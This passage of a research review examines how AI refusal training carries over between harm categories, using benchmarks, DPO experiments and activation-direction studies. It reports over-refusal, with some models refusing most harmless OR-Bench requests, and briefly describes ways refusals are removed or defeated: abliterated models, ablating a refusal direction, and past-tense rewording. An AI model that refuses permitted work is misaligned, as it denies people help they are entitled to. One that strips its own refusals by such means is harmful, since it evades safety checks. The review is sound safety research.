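where *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the item's difficulty, *a*ⱼ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A version with several dimensions gives each model several abilities. If refusal is a single trait, the extra abilities shouldn't improve predictions.

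For each of five different splits, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted each version to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by log-loss (lower is better), which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the version gave to the actual result.

| Version | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|
| One ability (best version) | 0.322 |
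| Three abilities, for standard, contextual and copyright prompts | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one for each of HarmBench's harm categories | 0.255 |

Standard prompts are direct requests, contextual prompts are requests placed inside a longer scenario, and copyright prompts are requests to reproduce protected text. The version with three abilities beat the best one-ability version in all five splits, so HarmBench measures more than one ability in these models. The data don't show how many, since the versions with three and seven predict about equally well. Stewart and colleagues prefer the three-ability version because it is simpler.

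The improvement is real but not enormous. Giving the actual result a probability of 72% every time would produce a log-loss of 0.322, and giving it 77% would produce 0.258. Always predicting the overall pass rate of 67%, regardless of model or prompt, would produce about 0.63. One ability per model, together with the difficulty of each prompt, therefore accounts for most of what can be predicted here. A model's overall score is still informative, although it measures more than one thing.

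Much of the separation comes from copyright. The abilities for standard and contextual prompts correlate at 0.785 across models, but the ability for copyright prompts correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. With seven abilities, the correlations between the other harms are mostly between about 0.65 and 0.85, while copyright's range from 0.34 to 0.64. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model can't recite a song it never memorised, even if it doesn't refuse. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so a developer could noticeably raise a model's overall score by reducing copyright reproduction, without making the model any more likely to refuse a dangerous request.

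To test whether refusal is a single trait once copyright is excluded, Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts and compared a one-ability model with a two-ability model. The two-ability model did better in all five splits, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293, where lower is better). Both models used the basic form described above. On the full benchmark, a one-ability model in that form had done much worse (0.470) than one in the best form (0.322), so a better one-ability model might have closed some of the gap. The evidence that the dangerous requests measure several traits is therefore fairly weak, and Stewart and colleagues say that the result doesn't establish two distinct traits.

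One study compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If refusal were a single trait, two models with the same overall ability would have the same chance of passing a given prompt, whichever company made them. On 13 of the 398 prompts, the companies differed by more than chance would explain. Matching models separately on standard, contextual and copyright prompts left only one such prompt. So two models with the same total can fail on different kinds of prompt, and a total that mixes those kinds can make this look like a difference between companies. However, the separate matching uses the same prompts that it tests, so it may also hide some real differences.

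The 81 models are a convenience sample, and none is newer than November 2025. Models from the same company share much of their training, so they aren't 81 independent cases. The scores depend on two AI judges and a strict pass mark, and HarmBench's own scoring method might give a different pattern. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that they examined only one benchmark.

Correlations of 0.65 to 0.85 show that models which refuse more of one harm tend to refuse more of another. Refusals may carry over between harms, or developers that take safety seriously may train against every harm on their lists, and most lists include HarmBench's topics, such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. Only an experiment that removes a harm from training can distinguish these explanations and show whether refusals extend to unseen categories.

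### Gaps between the best and worst categories

A single model's scores can differ widely between categories. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models and compared each model's best and worst categories within each test. The average gap was 16.8 percentage points in the safety tests, which mostly check whether a model avoids harmful answers, and 41.1 points in the over-refusal tests.

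Some of the gap between a model's best and worst category scores is due to chance. Two of the safety tests each have about 550 prompts in 14 categories, or roughly 39 per category. If a model's true pass rate were 95% in every category, its best and worst scores would still differ by about 11 points on average. XSTest, one of the over-refusal tests, has 450 prompts in 18 categories, and a model with a true pass rate of 90% in every category would have an average gap of about 21 points. Gaps also grow with the number of categories, so comparing them between tests is risky.

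Chance can't explain all the differences between categories, though. xAI's Grok 3 Mini scored above 90% in two of the five categories of the WildGuard safety test and below 70% in the other three. With about 150 prompts per category, chance would usually produce a gap of only about eight points. Deniz and colleagues still find more variation in over-refusal than in safety when they use the standard deviation across categories, which depends less on the number of categories. It was 12.4 points for over-refusal and 5.6 for safety. Models seem less consistent at answering harmless requests than at refusing harmful ones.

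Deniz and colleagues interpret the gaps as a form of overfitting, in which models learn to refuse the risks in their training data but fail to generalise to others. This is plausible, but the gaps don't establish it. For most of the 121 models, outsiders don't know which categories the refusal training covered. A model might score badly in a category because the developer left it out of training, trained on it badly, or has a policy that allows answers the judge labels unsafe.

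The choice of judge can also create a gap between the average and the worst category. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B averaged 85.6% across nine safety tests, but none of its individual scores was close to that. It scored at least 98.8% on seven tests, 42% on the one based on OpenAI's moderation data, and 31% on the one based on RealToxicity, a set of prompts for measuring toxic text. Those last two tests use outside moderation systems to score the answers, so the low scores could reflect how those systems classify the answers, a real weakness in the model, or both. Someone would have to read a sample of the answers to find out.

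All 20 models in the detailed results scored 100% on SimpleSafetyTests, which has about 20 prompts in each of five categories. A model that refused only 86% of requests in one category would still refuse all 20 about 5% of the time. A perfect score on a set this small therefore doesn't rule out fairly frequent failures in one category, and the set doesn't cover every kind of harm.

### What a higher worst-category score can cost

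Research on ordinary classifiers gives some idea of how average and worst scores move together. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They mainly measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups in a test. This corresponds to the worst-category refusal rate.

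Worst-group accuracy rose roughly linearly with adjusted accuracy, the average that weights every group equally. This is partly because the worst group is included in that average. The correlation still makes an equally weighted average a reasonable first guide for comparing models on the groups included in the test.

Worst-class accuracy is a better guide than overall accuracy to which version of a model to keep from a training run. When Yang and colleagues selected the version with the highest overall accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was on average 10.2 points below that of the best version available. Selecting by worst-class accuracy reduced the gap to 2.4 points. A class is one of the answers the classifier can give, so this method needs no group labels. For refusals, the nearest equivalent would be to compare each version's refusal rate on harmful prompts with its answer rate on harmless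 ones, and keep the version whose lower rate is highest. That seems a sensible default for a developer without category labels, but results on classifiers can't show that it works for chat models.

Yang and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy fell as worst-case precision rose. A class's precision is the share of predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest among the classes. For refusals, precision would be the share of refused requests that were harmful. A model can raise its score on its weakest category by refusing more requests that resemble that category, but its precision will then fall.

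Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. A model refuses 88 of these, along with 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones (99 requests), so 47% of its refusals are correct. The developer then trains harder on the weakest category, and the model now refuses 95 of the harmful requests but also 4% of the harmless ones (396 requests). Only 19% of its refusals are now correct. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the same change would lower that share only from 99% to 96%, and the developer might not notice. Harmful requests are usually a small share of real use, so a small rise in the over-refusal rate can mean many extra refusals.

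Chat models show signs of this trade-off. Among those Deniz and colleagues tested, models with higher safety scores tended to answer fewer harmless requests. The correlation was weak (−0.22, 95% interval −0.40 to −0.02), and it concerns average scores, so it can't show what happens to precision when a developer specifically raises the worst category's score. Some models with high safety scores did poorly on harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest safety score of the 20 models in the detailed results, at 99.3%, but it passed only 20% of OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 98.2% on safety and 15% on OR-Bench.

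GPT-4o scored 97.5% on safety and 93% on OR-Bench, so a model can do well on both. The trade-off is strictest for a model that can't get better at recognising harm and can only refuse more or less often. A model that learns to tell a request for malware from a question about antivirus software can refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones.

A worst-category score doesn't show whether the model also refuses harmless prompts, so testers also need the refusal rate on matched harmless prompts in each category. An average over-refusal rate isn't enough, because if refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5% to 50% in one of 45 categories, the average would rise by only one percentage point.

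## What ordinary refusal training does on missing and rare categories

A model can learn to refuse most requests in a harm category that makes up only 1% or 2% of its refusal training data, but it will probably refuse a smaller share of them than in a common category. There is much less evidence about categories with no training examples, and the most direct experiment tested a guard model rather than a chat model.

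### Rare categories

Unlike Deniz and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues knew which harms their models' refusal training covered. They started from abliterated versions of three models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B) and used known data to teach them to refuse again. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to 74% to 92% of the test prompts.

The new training used DPO on pairs from two public preference datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because "preferred" only meant the safer of two answers. In HH-RLHF, 87% of the rejected answers were safe, because "rejected" meant the less helpful one. Kumar and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs in which GPT-4o-mini judged the preferred answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. That left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs, and they trained on about 7,400 of them.

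The harmful test prompts came from AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. GPT-4o-mini sorted every training and test prompt into one of 11 harm categories or an "other" group. Seven categories were rare, each making up less than 5% of the training prompts. Together, they made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. After standard DPO, the harmful response rate was 29.7% in the rare categories and 16.5% in the rest. The last column of the table shows the results of a modified method, described below.

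| Category | Share of test prompts | Share of training prompts | Harmful response rate, standard DPO | Harmful response rate, staged method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 17.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 24.8% | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 11.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 4.4% | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 3.4% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
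| Economic harm | 7.6% | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 6.4% | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 11.8% | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 3.9% | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 3.9% | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 3.2% | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The well-represented categories include the "other" group, which raises their average considerably. Many prompts in this group aren't clearly harmful, so it is hard to say how often the model should have refused them. Without the group, the average would be 13.8%, less than half the rate in the rare categories.

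Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Illegal activity had 12 times as many training prompts as malware, yet its harmful response rate was only slightly lower. Child sexual abuse was the rarest category and had no harmful answers, although it had only about two dozen test prompts. Among the rare categories, the highest rates were for political campaigning and professional advice, which many developers allow to some extent. Models may be slower to learn to refuse these requests because the harm is less obvious. Isolating the effect of rarity would require training several copies of a model with different numbers of examples from the same category.

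These categories were also rare rather than unseen. If the training split has the same mix as the full dataset, it contains about 155 pairs on malware and 65 on child sexual abuse. Each prompt got only one label, so some prompts labelled as illegal activity probably also involved fraud or malware. A model trained with no examples of these harms might do much worse than 29.7%, and this experiment puts no bound on how much worse.

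The test prompts differ from the training prompts in more than their mix of harms, so some failures, even in well-represented categories, may be due to unfamiliar wording. But AdvBench was the easiest benchmark to tell apart from the training data (two-sample AUC of 0.998, against 0.978 for SORRY-Bench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI), and it didn't have the most failures. After standard DPO, the average harmful response rate was 21% on AdvBench and 27% on SORRY-Bench.

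### Training from easy examples to hard ones

The main purpose of the study was to test a change to DPO called Staged-Competence, which presents the training pairs in order of difficulty. It works like this:

1. The starting model writes its own answer to each training prompt.
2. A text encoder turns that answer, the safe answer and the unsafe answer into lists of numbers. The pair's score is the similarity between the model's answer and the safe one, minus the similarity between the model's answer and the unsafe one.
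3. The developer sorts the pairs from the highest score (easy) to the lowest (hard) and divides them into three equal groups.
4. DPO training begins on the easiest group. At first it uses only the easiest pairs in that group, and it gradually adds the harder ones.
5. At the end of the stage, the newly trained model replaces the frozen copy that DPO uses for comparison. Training then moves on to the next group.

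For example, if the model's answer has a similarity of 0.7 to the safe answer and 0.4 to the unsafe one, the pair scores 0.3 and comes early. If the similarities are 0.3 and 0.8, it scores −0.5 and comes late. Within each stage, the share of pairs in use grows roughly with the square root of elapsed time, reaching half after a quarter of the stage and 71% after half of it.

The fifth step matters because DPO compares the model with its frozen copy. As the model learns to favour safe answers more strongly than the copy, the training updates shrink. Replacing the copy resets the comparison to zero, and the updates become large again. The gap between the model's probabilities for safe and unsafe answers jumped at the start of each stage and ended up about 2.5 times as large as under standard DPO.

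Averaged over the three models and three benchmarks, the staged method cut the harmful response rate from 23.5% to 9.9%. The rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in the rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the well-represented ones. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the rare categories improved more, by 22 percentage points against 12. But both rates fell by about three quarters, so the method made the models safer overall while leaving the rare categories about as weak relative to the well-represented ones. Without the "other" group, the rate in the well-represented categories fell from 13.8% to 2.3%, a larger proportional drop than in the rare ones.

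The category figures for the staged method may also be too favorable. Together they imply an overall harmful response rate of 5.6%, which is lower than the method's average on any of the three benchmarks, the lowest being 5.9% on AdvBench. The category figures and the benchmark averages probably come from different training runs.

It isn't clear how much the order of difficulty contributes. A version that grew the pool of examples but kept the same frozen copy achieved 9.7 points of the 13.6-point improvement. A version that changed the frozen copy but shuffled the examples within each stage achieved only about 4.4 points. No version grew the pool in random order, so part of the benefit may come from repeating a small set of examples early in training, whether or not they are easy.

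With the method, the models still answered almost all the harmless requests in XSTest. The over-refusal rate went from 0.1% to 0.3% for Llama, stayed at zero for Qwen and fell from 1.6% to 1.1% for Yi. XSTest could still miss over-refusal on a rare subject, such as computer security. General ability fell slightly, with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropping by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

A developer who looked only at held-out data from the same source would have seen little difference between the methods. For Qwen, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the safe answer a higher probability rose from 86.1% to 88.8%, but its harmful response rate on the three benchmarks fell from 38% to 13%.

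The total amount of refusal training can also matter a great deal. In a separate set of single runs, halving the data for the staged method raised Qwen's average harmful response rate from 4% to 46%, but Llama's only from 11% to 12%. If removing a category also removes much of the data, a rise as large as Qwen's could have little to do with the missing harm. A larger dataset doesn't guarantee better results, though. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, another public dataset, standard DPO left harmful response rates of 72% for Llama and 59% for Qwen. They attribute this partly to noisier labels. The pairs also came from only 4,617 prompts, which may have limited what the models could learn about different harms.

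All these rates depend on GPT-4o-mini, which selected the training pairs, labelled the categories and judged the answers. Its judgements matched human labels on 93% of 200 sampled answers. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had labelled a harmful answer safe, so the true harmful response rates are probably a little higher than reported.

### Topics with no training examples

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* comes closer to testing unseen categories. It trains a guard model, LEG, on WildGuardMix, a public set of labelled prompts, either in full or with four topics withheld. The scores below are F1, which combines precision with the share of unsafe prompts that the model detects.

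| Topic | F1, trained on all topics | F1, topic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The paper calls 62.2 "still reasonable" for an unseen topic, but it probably means that LEG missed more than half of the copyright prompts. Only the unsafe prompts in WildGuardMix have topic labels, so a test on one topic presumably contains no safe prompts that LEG could wrongly flag. Precision is then 100%, and F1 is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the share of unsafe prompts detected. On this reading, LEG detected 77% of the copyright prompts when its training included the topic and 45% when it didn't. (The paper's discussion describes the score as accuracy, and if that is right, LEG detected 62%.)

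The smallest test consistent with both copyright scores has 31 prompts, of which LEG would have detected 24 with full training and 14 with copyright left out of training. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few prompts, the true detection rate for the withheld topic could be anywhere from under 30% to over 60%.

The researchers don't explain the copyright result. One likely reason is that the remaining training data included topics similar to the other three, but none obviously similar to copyright. LEG no longer had examples of disinformation campaigns, for instance, but it still had examples of misinformation that causes material harm. It had no examples of fraud, but it still had examples of cyberattacks.

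The other reason is that copyright requests can look harmless. A request for the first chapter of a new novel is worded just like a request for the first chapter of *Emma*, and the only difference is that the new novel is under copyright. A classifier that has learned to detect threats, deception or injury will find none in either request.

A researcher could separate these explanations by withholding a topic together with closely related ones, for example by removing all misinformation and disinformation from the training data. If LEG still detected disinformation, training on related topics would matter less than the nature of the harm.

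Memorisation, which Stewart and colleagues suggested as the reason copyright stood out on HarmBench, can't explain this result, because LEG only classifies requests.

Some harms missing from current lists may be more like copyright than violence. A manager can ask in ordinary workplace language which employees are thinking of joining a union, and the harm depends on the rights of people who aren't in the conversation. Good results on violent requests that were withheld from training would be weak evidence that a model will refuse the manager's request.

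### How far refusals spread between related subjects

If a model learns to refuse one subject, it should ideally refuse everything within that subject and nothing in related subjects. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, tested this with harmless concepts such as rivers. Earlier safety training would not have taught the models to refuse questions about them, so any refusals had to come from the experiment.

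Their benchmark, SELECT, takes 394 concepts from YAGO, a public database that records relations such as the fact that the Nile is a river and a river is a body of water. The researchers made a model refuse questions about one concept at a time and then measured three rates:

- how often it refused questions about the concept itself, such as rivers
- how often it refused questions about sub-concepts, such as the Nile
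- how often it still answered questions about parent and sibling concepts, such as bodies of water and oceans.

These are the average results for the four open models that they fine-tuned:

| Training | Refuses the concept | Refuses sub-concepts | Answers parents and siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 63% | 46% | 85% |

After imitation training, the model refused most questions about the sub-concepts, but also nearly a third of the questions about related concepts that it should have answered. Adding DPO reduced both kinds of refusal. Neither result is a clean test of refusal on unseen sub-concepts, because the training data for each concept included 20 questions about the concept and 20 about its sub-concepts.

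Instructing a model without giving it examples avoids that problem, although it isn't training. When Vasisht and colleagues told GPT-4o to refuse questions about a concept, it refused 98% of them but only 69% of the questions about sub-concepts. It still answered 95% of the questions about parent and sibling concepts. Across the techniques they tested, not knowing how the concepts were related could explain at most 35% of the failures on sub-concepts, so a model can know that the Nile is a river and still not apply a rule about rivers to it.

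SELECT also has 156 combinations of concepts, such as drinking alcohol in parks. These are closer to harm categories, which often combine an ordinary subject with a particular purpose or setting. On these combinations, imitation-trained models refused about 90% of the questions about sub-concepts, but they answered only 48% of the questions about parents and siblings, all of which they should have answered. Judged by refusals alone, the training generalised very well. Models could easily over-refuse in the same way around an unseen type of fraud, and only matched harmless prompts would reveal it.

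Refusals might carry over more readily from fraud to malware than from rivers to oceans. Fraud and malware both hurt people, which a model could learn from pretraining, but there is no shared reason to refuse requests about rivers and oceans.

### The same refusal for every prompt

Refusal datasets often pair thousands of different prompts with a few stock refusals. To study what a model learns from this, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a mixture of harmful and harmless instructions. In one version of the training data, every harmful instruction was paired with the same refusal. In another, each was paired with the same fluent but irrelevant sentence, and in a third, with a safe response written for that particular prompt.

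The score measured how closely the model's answers matched the target text. For both fixed sentences, the match was nearly perfect within about 100 training steps, on held-out harmful prompts as well as training prompts. The model learned to answer harmful requests with an irrelevant sentence about as quickly as it learned to refuse them. The prompt-specific responses scored much lower, as expected, because there are many ways to word them.

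The model still had to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, since the harmless ones had ordinary answers. But the held-out prompts came from the same dataset and shared its subjects and style, so a near-perfect score on them doesn't show that the model would refuse a different kind of harm, or even a familiar harm in a new form. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that rewording alone was enough to defeat the refusals of leading models.

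Models trained to refuse harmful prompts from one dataset still gave harmful answers to many prompts from another. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained three base models, each on 1,000 harmful instructions paired with stock refusals and 9,000 harmless instructions. Llama-3-8B, whose harmful instructions came from BeaverTails, then gave harmful answers to 42% of the prompts in AdvBench. The rates were 24% for Mistral-7B and 49% for Qwen2.5-7B, which were trained on different harmful datasets. AdvBench differs from the training data in style as well as in its mix of harms, so these failures can't all be due to unfamiliar harms.

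Released models also rely on stock refusals. When Zhang and colleagues gave 1,000 harmful instructions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, half of its answers began with "I cannot provide information".

Tailored refusals seem to help only somewhat. When the training answers explained what was wrong with each request, the harmful response rates on AdvBench fell to 35% for Llama, 11% for Mistral and 29% for Qwen. But on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the Llama model refused 75.5% after training on tailored answers and 76% after training on stock refusals. Tailored answers therefore probably did not teach it to recognise more kinds of harm, though they may have changed what it says once it has recognised one.

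### A category that OpenAI expanded after release

OpenAI extended its safety training and tests for conversations about mental health after it released GPT-5. At launch, the company said it was still developing better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress and strengthening the model's safety in this area. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced the number of responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%.

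That is a relative reduction, so its importance depends on the starting rate. If half of the responses fell short before the update, between 10% and 17.5% still would. If 5% fell short before, between 1% and 1.75% still would.

The model usually wasn't meant to refuse distressed users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company taught it to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care where appropriate. A model that refused to talk to a distressed person would fail this standard but might still get full marks on a test of refusals.

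OpenAI was already working on the subject when it launched GPT-5, so the earlier training may well have covered some of it. The change in testing is clearer. By the time it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added mental health (signs of delusions, psychosis or mania) and unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard pre-release safety tests.

The reduction shows that targeted work can improve a model's behaviour on a harm once the developer has identified it, but it is weak evidence of how well the earlier training had carried over to these conversations. Scores on OpenAI's harder tests would not settle that question either, because OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. It warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Choosing cases because a model failed on them makes that model look worse than it is, and a later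 version may score higher on them partly by chance.

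## Why refusals carry over from one harm to another

A model trained to refuse requests about fraud may also refuse requests about malware, even if its refusal training had no examples of malware. There are two main hypotheses about why. The general hypothesis is that the model has one internal signal that a request is harmful, which comes mostly from pretraining, and refusal training teaches it to refuse whenever that signal is strong. The category-specific hypothesis is that the model has separate signals for fraud, malware, hate speech and so on, and refusal training has to link each of them to refusal.

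The general and category-specific hypotheses make different predictions about unseen categories. If the general hypothesis is right, the model will refuse any harm it recognises, however little it resembles the harms in the training data, and adding more categories to that data will soon stop helping. If the category-specific hypothesis is right, the model will refuse unseen harms that resemble those in the training data but not others, even when it could explain exactly what is wrong with them. The guard model that missed many copyright requests fits both hypotheses, because its training data contained nothing closely related to copyright, and copyright violations are also hard to recognise as harmful.

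A model could also have both kinds of signal, and most of the evidence points that way.

### Directions in a model's activations

At each layer, a model's activations for a word are a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers can find a direction in this space by averaging the points for many harmful prompts, doing the same for many harmless ones, and drawing an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. A new prompt far along this direction resembles the harmful prompts in whatever ways the two sets differed, which may include length or tone as well as harm.

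Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions **a** and **b** agree:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart and have a cosine of 0.71. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives 0.012 as the chance value for one model, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance even though the angle is about 73°.

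Arditi and colleagues (2024) argued that a single direction controls refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes and reuses their method, which finds a direction by averaging as above. Removing the part of the activations that lies along this direction mostly stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction to the activations makes it refuse harmless ones. The fact that one direction works for many harms seems to support the general hypothesis, although averaging over a mixture of harms will always produce one direction, whether or not each harm also has its own.

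Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction in the model's activations for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Six concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crime. The others included refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them to the activations raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

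Cosines of about 0.5 between the directions are weaker evidence of a shared signal than they look, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same harmless average. If the averages for two categories are as far from each other as each is from the harmless one, the three points form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions have a cosine of exactly 0.5. The directions' similar effects on refusals aren't conclusive either, because refusal rates were close to their maximum at the strengths reported, which left little room for differences.

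When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, refusals of harmful requests collapsed across the categories from SORRY-Bench and WildGuard, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. So refusals of different harms depend on something in common that other refusals depend on less.

### What remains without the shared part

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tested whether individual harm categories have their own signals in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 100 pairs of prompts in each of 11 categories. The prompts in each pair were as alike as possible except for the harm. In one pair, the user wants a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis in one prompt and heirloom tomatoes in the other.

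Each category's pairs gave a direction **v**, and another 100 pairs drawn from all the categories gave a general harm direction **g**. With **g** scaled to length 1, the category's own signal is what remains after subtracting the part of **v** that lies along **g**:

**v** − (**v** · **g**)**g**.

For example, if **v** is (3, 4) and **g** is (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 4), which is at right angles to **g**.

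The researchers added each remainder to the activations for harmless prompts. If the general hypothesis were the full explanation, the remainders would contain only the topic, and adding them would not make a harmless prompt seem harmful. Adding the remainders for two categories, "adult content" and "hate, harassment and violence", made all three models much more likely to say that a harmless prompt could cause harm. The effect was smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation, and weak or absent for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice. The categories ranked in nearly the same order by effect size in every model, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

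The models refused the harmful prompts about malware and fraud, so they must have been using some signal. It was probably mostly a general signal of harmfulness, in which case refusals learned from other harms would plausibly extend to malware and fraud. Refusals of adult content may depend more on training examples of that content.

Some remainders also made models refuse harmless prompts, but the order of the categories varied more between models (rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80). The remainder for adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. Park and colleagues used a stronger push for Qwen than for the other two, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable between models.

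They also found that adding a remainder at one layer usually moved the activations in later layers towards the general harm direction, and by more than adding a random direction did. Category-specific signals may therefore feed into a general one as the model processes the prompt. An unseen harm with its own signal could still trigger a refusal if the later layers convert that signal into the general one too.

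*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives further evidence that refusal has category-specific parts. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, removing features aligned with one category's direction selectively reduced refusals in that category, which should not happen if every refusal depends on the same signal.

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, seems to favour the general hypothesis much more strongly. It trained a probe, a simple classifier based on one direction in the activations, for each of 55 narrow harms, such as employment scams. In all but one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variance across the 55 probes.

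However, each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts, with ten ordinary instructions as the safe examples. The probes may have agreed because they all learned to tell one dataset from another. They averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data from the same sources, but the combined probes averaged 65% on HarmBench's harmful requests and a set of school maths problems, where guessing would give 50%. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct, they did much worse on HarmBench and tended to label its harmful requests as safe. One probe for tax planning responded strongly to the word "medicines". Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were still accurate on the original data, so whatever the probes detected was not confined to one direction.

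### Changing one harm and testing another

Similar directions don't guarantee that training on one harm will affect another. A more direct test is to change a model using one harm and then see how it responds to a different one.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights (the numbers learned in training) that most helped a model write harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. These made up only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion.

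To see whether harms share these weights, they found them using category X and tested the model on category Y:

1. A language model labelled every prompt in AdvBench with all the categories it touched.
2. The researchers kept prompts that belonged to X but not to Y, and checked by hand that none from Y remained.
3. They tested on prompts from Y in a different dataset, HEx-PHI, after removing any that also belonged to X.

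For instance, when X was malware and Y was privacy violation, they excluded requests for malware that steals personal data. A leave-one-category-out test needs the same care with overlapping labels.

Removing the weights identified using only malware prompts greatly reduced harmful answers about hate speech, physical harm and adult content, even when the researchers had disabled the model's refusals. The effect carried over between almost all pairs of categories, but a developer can't assume that every pair is linked, even among familiar harms. The researchers skipped any pair that left fewer than 50 prompts for finding the weights, because removing weights found with smaller sets often damaged the model's general abilities, so rare harms are the least likely to have been tested.

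These results concern writing harmful answers, which is different from refusing to write them. In the same study, removing the weights for either behavior left the other intact. The results show that models treat many harms alike internally, but they are only indirect evidence that refusals carry over.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tested refusals themselves. They edited models to refuse more requests in one category, changing less than 5% of the weights, and then measured refusals in other categories of SORRY-Bench. These are the refusal rates before and after an edit that used only prompts about crime:

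| Test prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Gemma-3-4B, before | Gemma-3-4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88% | 98% | 64% | 93% |
| Hate and related | 76% | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| Sexual and related | 68% | 98% | 70% | 90% |
| Legal and related | 65% | 100% | 30% | 95% |
| Health | 50% | 90% | 10% | 60% |

In Llama, different categories of harm also shared many of the weights that mattered most for refusals. The average overlap that Kasliwal and colleagues report implies that two categories typically shared about 73% of their most important components, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

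This is the strongest sign so far that refusals carry over, but the models had already been trained to refuse. Llama refused half the health prompts before the edit, so the edit may have strengthened refusals from earlier training. SORRY-Bench also has no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the model became more reluctant to discuss health in general. On a separate set of harmless prompts, refusals rose only from 1.2% to 2.6% for Llama and from 0.4% to 2.8% for Gemma.

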